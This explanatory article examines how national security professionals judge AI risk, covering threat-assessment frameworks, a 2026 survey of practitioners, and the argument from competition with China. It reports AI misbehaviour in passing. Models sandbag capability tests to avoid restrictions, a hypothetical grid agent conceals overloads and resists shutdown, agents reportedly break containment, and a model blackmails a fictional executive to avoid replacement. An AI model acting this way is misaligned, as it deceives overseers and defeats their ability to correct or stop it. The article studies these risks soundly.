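# AI risk arguments that persuade national security and foreign policy professionals

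## How national security professionals judge a threat

National security professionals work, or used to work, on defense, intelligence, diplomacy and homeland security. They include military officers, diplomats, intelligence analysts, civil servants and the think tank staff who advise them. Since the early 2020s, researchers, AI companies and campaigners who worry about severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence have tried to interest these professionals in the problem. Some of their arguments are about threats from other people, such as a rival government that gets powerful AI first, a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a pathogen, or a hacker who uses AI to find flaws in software. Others are about the AI itself, which might escape its makers' control and, in the most extreme versions, kill everyone. Many of those who make these arguments believe that the ones about other people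 are more persuasive to this audience, though few have measured it.

National security professionals matter as an audience because governments rely on them to handle weapons, export controls, secret intelligence and emergencies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 AI experts, who placed the main responsibility for AI risks on governments and regulators together with the developers of general-purpose models. The experts also rated national security among the sectors most exposed. The profession's worries also turn into policy. In 2026 the White House issued an executive order on voluntary early government access to new AI models, which TechTarget, a technology trade outlet, traced to a scare about cyberattacks.

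National security professionals judge new threats using habits they learned from their institutions. The American and British governments publish a good deal about the official method, but working analysts follow it more loosely than the documents suggest.

### Capability and intent

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer described governments as perceiving threat by multiplying estimated capability by estimated intent. Vandepeer (2011) found in *Rethinking threat* that intelligence agencies had worked this way long before Singer wrote it down, and that agencies in the United States, Britain and Australia went on doing so for five decades with little change.

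Threat is the product of capability and intent, so it is zero if either one is zero. France could do terrible damage to the United States with its nuclear weapons, but American officials don't worry about this because France has no intent to attack. A hostile group that can do little more than run a website also poses little threat.

Capability is easier to observe than intent, so analysts often infer intent from capability. An intelligence veteran writing for the CIA (2022) contrasts an armored brigade parked in its garrison with the same brigade moving toward a border. The tanks are the same, but only the movement is evidence of a plan. Agencies list such signs ahead of time and watch for them, a practice they call indications and warning.

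The formula has critics inside the field. Vandepeer argues that it suited Cold War states, whose armies and leaders were known, but works poorly for loose terrorist networks. He tests the formula on the September 2001 attacks, the 2002 Bali bombings and the 2005 London bombings. A 2009 handbook chapter, *Terrorist Threat Analysis*, proposed a third factor, the adversary's authority to strike a given target in a given way.

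The formula is also hard to apply to AI because it includes intent. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) defines intent in its official glossary of risk terms as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective". An official asked about an AI system's intent would naturally answer that it has none. The formula then gives a threat of zero, and the official sees no reason to discuss it further.

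AI researchers use propensity in place of intent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by a large international team, an AI system could escape human control only if it had sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Propensity here means a tendency visible in the system's behavior, so judging it requires no view on whether the system has a mind. An official who accepts that a brigade's movements reveal a plan might also accept that an AI system's behavior reveals a propensity, but that is a guess, and nobody has demonstrated it.

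### Threats, hazards and vulnerabilities

DHS sometimes uses "threat" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean a danger aimed at a target. A hazard is a source of harm that isn't aimed at anything, and a vulnerability is a feature that leaves a target open to either one. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) gives the New Orleans levees as an example of vulnerability. Hurricane Katrina was a hazard, and the levees failed, some of them at water levels they were supposed to withstand. In this tradition, risk is the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

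A hypothetical example in the DHS glossary shows that a natural hazard can account for nearly all of a facility's risk. In the example, there is a 5 percent chance that somebody attacks the facility, a 10 percent chance that the guards fail to stop them, and a 30 percent chance that the security equipment also fails, so the probability of a successful attack is 0.15 percent. Adding a 20 percent chance of a natural disaster brings the total chance of damage to about 20.1 percent. The profession therefore does consider harms that nobody intends. People who have spent their careers on floods and chemical spills are presumably more used to thinking about such harms than people who have spent theirs on the Russian military.

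AI fits the scheme awkwardly, though, because the 2010 DHS glossary has no category for a technological hazard that reacts to the measures against it. DHS defines adaptive risks as those from people who change their behavior in response to defenses, such as drug dealers who move a few blocks away when police occupy a corner. Non-adaptive risks, such as tornadoes, come from nature and technology and do not respond to defenses. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions.

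The two communities also use the same words differently, which can derail a meeting. Bengio and colleagues define a vulnerability as a weakness that a malicious actor could exploit, so a levee that fails in a storm would not count. *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) is about unintended failures. Its use of "threat" is ordinary English but incorrect under the strict DHS distinction.

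### Odds and worst cases

American intelligence analysts are supposed to use a fixed vocabulary for likelihood. Vague phrases had caused trouble for decades. The CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, for example, discusses an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility" without giving odds. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the ODNI, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, now ties each term to a range. "Almost no chance" means 1 to 5 percent, "very unlikely" 5 to 20, "unlikely" 20 to 45, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99. A former analyst claims in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the scale.

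Put the AI experts' estimates through this vocabulary and something odd happens. Even assuming that governments and companies take sensible, cost-effective precautions, the panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave a 12 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 9 percent from misaligned AI. An intelligence analyst would have to call both "very unlikely". Saeri and colleagues point out that many systems of risk regulation would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The same number can sound like reassurance in one office and an emergency in another. (The figures are averages of personal judgments, and the threshold for catastrophe was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or some equivalent harm to society. One very expensive hurricane can pass the second of those.)

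ODNI also requires analysts to separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgment, which reflects the quality of the evidence, and forbids them to state both in one sentence. The evidence on loss of control of AI is poor and experts disagree widely, so an honest assessment would carry low confidence whatever likelihood it gave. A busy reader could easily mistake that for a dismissal of the risk. But ODNI tells analysts to examine alternatives with particular care when an improbable event could have a large impact, which gives them an official basis for raising an unlikely disaster.

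Planners care less about odds than analysts do. American military doctrine has intelligence staff identify both the enemy's most likely course of action and its most dangerous one, according to The Lightning Press' *Joint Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment*. British officials prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK Cabinet Office describes as the worst plausible version of a risk after planners exclude highly unlikely variations. In a government method paper from the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials ask for a scenario that is "challenging yet plausible".

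National security planners are willing to prepare for unlikely events, but they need to find them plausible, and plausibility tends to come from precedent. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register rates a nationwide power cut as low in likelihood and catastrophic in impact, and draws on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. There is no comparable precedent for an AI system that nobody can switch off.

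### Misuse, accident and structure

AI specialists sort risks by cause. The most common split is between misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, and accidents, in which the system does something nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) thought this split left too much out and added structural risk, in which a technology makes harm more likely by changing the incentives and pressures around it.

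They tell the categories apart by asking whose behavior would have to change. To prevent misuse, change the motives or the access of a malicious person. To prevent an accident, make an engineer more careful or more competent. With a structural risk, replacing any one person leaves the danger about where it was. Their historical example is the railways of 1914. On one reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, and so helped to start a war although every train ran as its designers intended. (Historians still argue about this.)

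A second example shows how an apparent accident can have structural causes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. They feared that a jerky ride would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

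*Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. In the comments, one person reads the post as saying that the worst outcomes could come from negligence, which is neither malicious nor quite accidental. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replies that "accident" does imply blame when a company has released a product, and he gives Boeing's 737 MAX as an example.

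Two further terms overlap with the three. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It can arise because they gave the system a poor stand-in for what they wanted, or because it learned the wrong lesson in training. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. Misalignment is the route to loss of control that worries researchers most, but they note that a person could also instruct a system to undermine control, which would make it a case of misuse.

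### One blackout, six labels

In a hypothetical case, a regional grid operator lets an AI agent balance supply and demand, with permission to open and close breakers. One hot evening the agent cuts power in the wrong places, the fault spreads, and nine million people lose power for two days. The response depends on how officials label the incident.

| Label | What investigators find | Who responds | Whose conduct would have to change |
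|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a state | A foreign intelligence service fed the agent false readings | Intelligence and cyber agencies, then diplomats, perhaps the military | The foreign government's |
| Misuse by a criminal | An extortion gang did the same | Police and prosecutors | The gang's |
| Accident | The agent misread a faulty sensor | The grid operator, its supplier, the energy regulator | The engineers' |
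| Misalignment | The agent had learned to protect its reliability score by concealing overloads | The AI developer; no agency has an obvious claim | The developer's, in training and testing |
| Loss of control | The agent overrides the operators and restarts after each shutdown | Emergency managers, cyber agencies and the developer, all at once | That of whoever gave it the permissions, too late |
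| Structure | Every operator in the region had cut its night staff to match rivals' costs | Legislators, months later | The whole industry's |

Nine million people lose power in every row of the table, but the first row could start an international crisis and the last might lead to a committee hearing. Officials would have to pick a label in the first hours, before they had the evidence for it, and more than one row could be true. Most of the rows share one vulnerability, the permission to open breakers. Bengio and colleagues list the features of a setting that most affect the risk as a system's permissions, its access to the outside world, and the importance of what it is connected to.

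Governments have strong reasons to give each threat a single label, because the label settles which agency is responsible for it. According to the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), a department or other public body is responsible for each national risk and assesses its likelihood and impact. The British register puts cyber, state threats, and accidents and systems failures under separate themes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the register has one set of scenarios for cyberattacks on water and police systems and another for a mass IT outage like the one a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in 2024. TechTarget suggests that security dangers get attention ahead of others because officials can easily identify them and assign them to someone. If so, AI misuse has an advantage with this audience before anyone assesses how likely it is, because police forces and spy agencies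 already exist, while there are few agencies for misaligned AI.

### What it means to be persuaded

Claims that an argument "works" on national security professionals conflate believing that a risk is real, ranking it above every other danger that competes for the same budget and time, and taking up work on it. A colonel may believe that AI could escape human control but rank that risk ninth and continue to focus on Taiwan.

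Surveys can measure both belief in a threat and its ranking against others, provided they ask about both. The two can differ, even among AI experts. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI came 20th of 24 risks by severity but eighth when the experts named their top concerns, though only people with expertise in each risk rated its severity. A 2026 survey asked national security professionals about AI. Surveys rarely measure whether anyone acted afterward.

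Tabletop exercises, in which officials play out their decisions in an invented crisis, come closer to showing how they would act in a real one. But players have to accept the premise to take part, so an exercise in which ministers respond quickly to a runaway AI is weak evidence that they expect one.

Public statements are plentiful but hard to interpret. At a May 2025 Council on Foreign Relations panel, *National Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the moderator asked three speakers what national security meant to them where AI was concerned. They were Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and congressman who was then chief strategy officer of CHAOS Industries; Adam Segal, who runs the council's digital policy program; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Hurd talked about whether the CIA and the National Security Agency were using AI, and about China teaching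 it to six-year-olds. Segal raised proliferation to smaller actors and the danger that uncertainty itself might tempt governments to act rashly. Clark named adoption, global competition and misuse. None of their opening answers mentioned AI systems escaping control. That fits the view that national security professionals think first of misuse and rivals, but it was one panel, two of the three speakers worked in industry, and people on a stage tend to talk about what they think their audience came to hear.

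Career moves are the best evidence for the third sense, because people give something up when they quit a job. But such moves are rare, and a general who joins an AI company may have been persuaded of the risk or attracted by the salary. Policy shows what an institution was willing to adopt, usually after a fight among people with different motives. The 2026 executive order shows that a president can sign a policy defended with a cyber argument, but not how many of the officials involved believed the argument or what else they wanted from the order.

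## What a 2026 survey found they fear most

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published the answers of 111 national security practitioners to more than 70 questions about AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, wrote that they knew of no earlier public data on how this community specifically sees the technology. Part of the reason is that these people are hard to survey. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects expert predictions and worked on the survey, said at the launch that her organization had found them very difficult to reach. Mauro (2026) compiled her remarks and others from the event in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

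### Who answered

The researchers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered each person $150 for completing the questionnaire, which took 30 to 50 minutes. They collected responses from April 30 to July 15, 2026, sixteen through interviews and the rest online.

Of the 111 respondents, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government. Their median service was ten years, and the longest was 42. Among those with government experience, 47 percent had served in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President (which includes the National Security Council staff) and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. Some had been under secretaries or lieutenant generals.

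The respondents were presumably also far more involved with AI than the average colonel or diplomat. Ninety-three percent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. More than half named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, while 16 percent named intelligence. An advocate of AI risk work would expect an easier conversation with them than with most of their colleagues.

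The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, supported the survey. It has a position on some of the issues the survey covered, since it hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

### Ranking a threat and estimating its odds

The researchers asked for several kinds of judgment, which are easy to mix up.

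| Kind of judgment | What the researchers asked for | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | The top three threats from AI to US national security | Adversarial misuse 72 percent, disinformation 51, humans gradually ceding agency to AI 39, security flaws in AI systems 39 |
| Probability | The chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33 percent; the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 |
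| Severity | The chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent |
| Severity | The chance that AI drives humanity extinct within 50 years | A majority said below 1 percent |
| Tolerance | The highest chance of catastrophe that society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | 35 percent said below 1 percent, 26 percent said 5 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a figure |

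Misuse here meant things like AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons. Ceding agency is a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another until they no longer make many of the important ones.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has misreported the survey's 33 percent figure. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), says 33 percent of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control with no way to regain it. In fact, the median respondent put the chance of this at 33 percent, so at least half thought it less likely than not. Mauro reports that at the launch Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, nonetheless described respondents as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years.

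IST led its press release with the 61 percent who put the chance of catastrophe at or above the highest chance they thought society should accept. But only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both questions, so the 61 percent is 34 people. Twenty-five of them chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. The other nine chose the same range for both, so one of them might have estimated 2 percent and been willing to accept 4. Even if the 56 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so the true figure could be slightly less than half. Still, 25 experienced people think the country is running a risk they consider unacceptable.

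### How one person can give all these answers

Respondents typically ranked misuse first. Their median best guess was that AI would match people in every field by 2032. The typical respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at roughly 33 percent, the chance that AI kills more than 10 million people by 2050 at 3 percent, and the chance of extinction at half a percent. These answers are consistent for someone who thinks that losing control of AI would usually be survivable, though an AI safety researcher might see them as a misunderstanding.

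If AI escaping control caused every catastrophe she has in mind, one loss of control in eleven would end in mass death (3 percent out of 33). She presumably blames some of the 3 percent on terrorists with engineered pathogens. If she blames two thirds of it on them, only one loss of control in 33 ends that way. The two estimates cover different periods, but this doesn't change much, because the ten years end in 2036 and a disaster would have another 14 years to follow. She has good reason to rank misuse first, since on these numbers it is twice as likely as loss of control to kill 10 million people, and criminals are already using AI in ordinary cyberattacks.

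A respondent's answer depends a lot on what she pictures when she reads "outside human control". In a review listed in *All Governances Papers*, researchers at the AI safety organization Apollo Research found that some definitions of loss of control include failures that already happen in current systems, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. Someone who pictures a rogue program spreading through commercial networks could answer 75 percent without much alarm, while someone who pictures machines running the planet might answer 15 percent and be very worried. The answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, with fewer near the median, which may mean that respondents had two different events in mind or that they simply disagreed.

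Some respondents may also never have compared their answers. According to IST's press release, the loss-of-control question was about AI that people have no way of bringing back under control. Anyone who took this literally, answered 33 percent, and then put extinction below 1 percent must think that humanity would probably survive permanently losing control of AI. That view is coherent, since an economy could depend on AI too heavily to turn it off, but a busy official may not have worked it out halfway through a questionnaire. Some of the forecasts were plainly careless. When asked for the years by which advanced AI would arrive with 10, 50 and 90 percent probability, 17 of the 111 respondents gave dates in an impossible order, and two more had them exactly backward.

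The word "threat" may also have skewed the ranking. The researchers asked about threats to US national security, not hazards. An official trained in the DHS distinction between the two could rank a malfunctioning AI below a hostile government no matter how dangerous she thought the malfunction was.

Answers to a separate question about military uses of AI give this some support. Sixty-two percent of respondents said one of their top three worries was that AI will speed up operational decisions beyond what human commanders can keep up with. This worry scored higher than the worry that adversaries' AI will erode American superiority. Commanders could fall behind even if nobody attacked, no AI escaped, and every system worked as designed, which makes this a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. Respondents who took the optional questions on nuclear weapons likewise feared accidental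 use more than a deliberate strike.

IST published the answers to each question separately, except for a comparison of risk with tolerance, so the people who ranked misuse first may not be the people who gave 33 percent. It has invited other researchers to analyze the data, and they could check whether the two groups overlap.

### Whether loss of control "lands less well"

Respondents put misuse 33 points ahead of ceding agency as a priority, which fits what advocates often say, that loss-of-control arguments persuade this audience less than misuse arguments do. But most respondents seem to believe that loss of control is possible. Eighty-seven percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to AI operating outside human control within ten years, and none of the 42 who answered the optional cybersecurity questions was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had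 exceeded its scope.

Respondents also gave low priority to another risk that most of them accepted. Eighty-seven percent agreed that AI can work out sensitive information from openly available data, but only 6 percent ranked this among the top three threats, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. More respondents ranked ceding agency among the top three.

Even the gap in priority depends partly on the researchers' decision to combine biological and cyber weapons into a single option. Had they listed each separately, the votes for misuse would have been split, and no single item might have reached 72 percent. The published results also include no estimate of the probability of misuse to compare with the 33 percent, so they don't show which of the two dangers respondents consider more likely.

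Respondents were divided over how to balance speed and safety in AI development. Thirty-eight percent chose a balanced approach, 32 percent leaned toward safety or strongly prioritized it, and 29 percent favored speed. Only 2 percent strongly prioritized speed. Just one in ten wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly the kind that most worries loss-of-control researchers. Most rated testing effective against catastrophic risks, though Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the share as 74 percent in one place and 79 percent in another. More than half also expected AI to raise the risk of escalation with China.

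These findings don't show which arguments persuaded the respondents, because nearly all of them had engaged with AI policy before the survey began and the researchers didn't ask what had drawn them to it. In written comments, a smaller group complained that their community underrates misalignment and loss of control, and several said that officials have no framework for acting on warning signs. Others dismissed the idea of AGI. In the foreword, the retired Air Force lieutenant general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, wrote that the community has reached the right conclusion but its institutions have failed to act on it. If so, believing in a risk often doesn't lead people to work on it, even when they have the rank to do something.

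The claim that misuse arguments persuade officials better rests on inference, and testing it would take an experiment. A researcher could randomly assign half of a group of officials to read a briefing that opens with bioweapons and the other half to read one that opens with AI escaping control, then compare what the two halves believed, how they ranked the risk, and whether they accepted, say, an invitation to a follow-up meeting. IST gave everyone the same questions and no arguments. If Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are right that there was no public data on this community's views before theirs, nobody had published such an experiment by September 2026.

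### Selection, order and timing

The researchers concede that they probably overrepresented people who see AI as an important policy issue, which makes the absolute numbers unreliable. A random sample of 111 defense and diplomatic officials would surely include many who had never thought about AI escaping control. Those officials might answer far below 33 percent, or they might answer higher, since people with no settled view sometimes pick a number near the middle of the scale.

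IST recruited through its own contacts and publishes research on loss of control, so its sample leans toward people likely to take that danger seriously. They still put misuse first by 33 points, so the gap is probably at least as wide among officials with less exposure to AI. In the written answers, respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security sector underestimates the pace of AI progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote.

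Every respondent saw the options in the same order. People tend to favor items near the top of a list, so if misuse came early, its position may explain part of its lead. Only a very large bias could erase a 33-point lead, but a smaller one could easily have changed the order of lower-ranked threats, such as the two that tied at 39 percent. In the sixteen interviews, people may have been reluctant to tell a researcher from a think tank concerned about AI that the whole subject seemed silly. All the respondents were based in the United States, and the researchers warn against applying the results to other countries.

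The survey's timing may matter more than any of this. It opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a new AI model, and closed on July 15. Six days later, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. By early August, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had also reported incidents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe these as cases in which advanced models broke out of their containment and acted against real systems. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for a briefing.

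In the press release, Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results. She is probably right, if only because planners rely heavily on precedent and the respondents had none of this kind when they answered. It is harder to say which answers would have changed. An official could read a story about an AI agent breaking into a company's servers as evidence that people are losing control of AI, or as one more hack. If officials saw it as a hack, cybersecurity would rise in the ranking and loss of control would stay where it was.

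### AI experts and Canadian officials

AI specialists surveyed in late 2025 also put weapons and cyberattacks first, which suggests that the focus on misuse is not particular to national security professionals. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, mostly from universities and other research organizations, and only about one in twenty worked in government. Twenty-seven percent chose weapons and cyberattacks as one of their three top concerns. They had 24 risks to choose from, so their votes were bound to spread more thinly than those in the IST survey. Power centralization, in which AI concentrates wealth and influence in a few hands, came second among the experts but was not among the four threats that IST's respondents ranked highest. Disinformation came third, with 22 percent.

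The experts also rated misuse as somewhat more likely than misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe, although nearly half of them claimed expertise in AI that pursues its own goals. Assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and misaligned AI about 17 percent. Advocates who lead with misuse because they think officials need a tailored argument are therefore following much the same order of concern as AI specialists.

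The two groups seem to differ more in how likely they think a catastrophe is. Only 40 percent of IST's respondents put the chance of any kind of AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent or more. The experts' average was 9 percent for misaligned AI alone, by 2030 and with precautions in place. Much of the difference must come from definitions, since IST required ten million deaths and the experts' threshold was far lower. A few very high answers can also pull up the experts' averages. The two studies are not entirely separate, since Tkeshelashvili is a listed author of the expert study, and many of its authors also served on the panel.

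Canadian officials have discussed more extreme futures, but the setting makes it hard to tell what they themselves think. On March 26, 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people together in Ottawa. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures for 2030 that the organizers prepared. In the mildest, AI progress stalls. In the next, AI comes close to human ability in most fields. Two more involve superintelligence that people can control, with either several rival systems or a single dominant one. In the last, superintelligence escapes control and destroys or disempowers humanity.

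The organizers chose these futures to draw attention to neglected dangers, so officials' attendance at a discussion of rogue superintelligence doesn't show that they would have raised it themselves. One recommendation raised at the workshop was a worldwide halt to building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process judges the risk tolerable. The published summary records no vote, and the meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so the proposal may have come from a serving intelligence officer or from one of the AI researchers.

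The concerns that recurred across the day were more familiar, including pre-emptive strikes between rival states, weak governance, a polluted information environment and the permanent loss of human expertise. In discussing the future where AI stops short of human level, one participant warned that after "deep automatization" people would no longer know how to do the work by hand. An American respondent to the IST survey had a similar worry about atrophied skills and backups that AI had quietly removed. This is the gradual loss of control that 39 percent of IST's respondents put in their top three. An official can worry about it without believing that an AI system has goals of its own.

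## The argument from competition with China

Misuse by adversaries came first among the threats in the 2026 survey, and for American officials the adversary with the most capable AI is China. People who want the national security community to take advanced AI seriously have often begun there. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI will give decisive military and economic power to whoever has it first.
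2. China is trying to get it, or will try once its leaders see what it is worth.
3. The American lead is small, and China can steal what it can't build.
4. Advanced AI, including the security of the companies that develop it, is therefore a first-order defense problem.

The argument from competition with China does not depend on any AI system misbehaving, so an official can accept all of it and still think that talk of AI escaping control is science fiction. This makes the argument easy to accept, but someone who accepts it may still not care about AI risk.

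### From an essay to a House hearing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he cites the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If each calendar year brought ten years of progress, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. He thinks such a lead might even let the country that holds it destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

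Leopold Aschenbrenner saw two ways for China to catch up. It could outbuild the United States, since over the previous decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the whole American grid has, and its chips, though worse, were good enough. It could also steal the algorithms or a finished model, because American AI companies guarded them so poorly. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), an article on the news site Axios, quotes his prediction that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He thought this would become the national security establishment's "single greatest regret" of the decade.

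He argues that a larger lead would give a country more room to work on safety. A country two months ahead would have no time to stop and check whether its AI is trustworthy, but one two years ahead could pause for six months at a critical moment or move a large share of its computing power to safety research. He calls an early treaty with China "fanciful" and would offer Beijing a deal only once the United States was clearly winning.

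Jake Sullivan made a milder version of the argument in January 2025, with three days left as President Biden's national security adviser. In a phone call reported in the Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, he warned that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. He wanted Washington to protect its early lead and also to work with Xi Jinping on global rules. "I personally am not an AI doomer," he said. According to Axios, Biden's senior officials worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but in private they always returned to the need to beat China.

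Members of Congress made a fuller version of the argument that June, at the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, opened by describing a new Cold War with AI at its center. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a machine army. He connected the clip to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI.

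Mark Beall, who helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center before going into advocacy, told the committee that there were two races. The first is the familiar contest with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage. The second is the race toward superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time, because people might lose control of what they build. He asked for a classified government program to measure the risks of both weaponization and loss of control. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, and described a test in which his company's own model tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced.

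Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". The transcript mostly supports this. Members asked about sleeper agents, AI that designs its successors, and where the red lines were. But they heard loss of control described largely as something that might happen in China. When Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether the blackmail test should worry him, Clark said no, because American companies publish such research, and suggested worrying about Chinese models instead. After a further answer, Dunn said, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of its AI, but her time ran out and she requested written answers.

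### Why the argument suits this audience

The formula that judges a threat by its capability and intent works for China, but not for an AI system, whose intent is hard to determine. American agencies have spent decades collecting evidence of what Beijing wants. They also have budgets for countering China and officials who know how to run export controls, so an official who accepts the argument can quickly start drafting a rule on chips. Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist who testified alongside Beall and Clark, said his first job in defense had been on export controls.

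The argument also requires officials to accept very little that they don't already believe. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Robert Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that "China bad" was one of the few things people in American policy could agree on. Supporters of a measure that would hurt China didn't need to say what it was for or how they would know it had worked.

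Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, put rivalry with China in the first pillar of its national security work, as it explained in *Beyond Export Controls*. That pillar covers miscalculation, unstable crises and the need to include AI risks in wargames. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, argues that the military profession should help the "Free World" win the AGI race and also avert the existential risks that would remain after a win.

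Word choice also matters. At the hearing, Beall thanked Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, for saying "weaponize" instead of "misuse", because he wanted strong language that made the stakes clear.

The argument's popularity among national security and foreign policy professionals is weak evidence that it persuades them, because most were worried about China before anyone mentioned AI to them. A better test would be whether officials who became interested in AI because of the China argument later spent time on AI risks unrelated to China, but nobody seems to have measured that.

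### Is China racing toward AGI?

Aschenbrenner expected an extraordinary Chinese effort if and when the party grasped what AGI would mean. Toner doubted in 2025 that it had. She saw Chinese companies such as DeepSeek betting on ever larger models, but little sign that the leadership shared Silicon Valley's belief that AGI was close. She described China as pursuing both general-purpose AI and, through a program called "AI Plus", practical applications.

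Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that China is prioritizing AI applications. Jim VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described officials intent on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the focus on applications partly to industry constraints and partly to Beijing's own priorities. Scholars often describe the Chinese approach as frugal innovation or self-reliance, according to Haiqing Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*. In December, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported an official figure of more than 80 percent for AI's "penetration rate" in key industries, without explaining how it was calculated. Officials listed mining, work at heights and disaster response as priorities for the next five years.

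This doesn't settle the matter, because a government might plan for AGI without announcing it, and private companies can pursue AGI without a national plan. Krishnamoorthi may be right about an all-out push, although he offered no evidence about AGI in particular.

The AGI question matters less to many defense officials than it does to AI researchers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of Chinese military procurement documents that found sustained interest in using AI to detect American ships and space assets. They also cite a journalistic investigation into a proposed deal in which Russia would trade combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. A defense planner can worry about these developments without having any view on superintelligence. But this evidence supports only a weaker version of the argument, in which AI is one of several important military technologies. That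 version gives no special reason to fear what a future AI system might do by itself.

Mahnken suspected that China was not having a similar discussion about AI's dangers and so would not slow down. In Xinhua's report, the same planning agency promises to strengthen AI regulation by 2030. Because this is only an official promise, it is weak evidence against his view.

### How long a lead lasts

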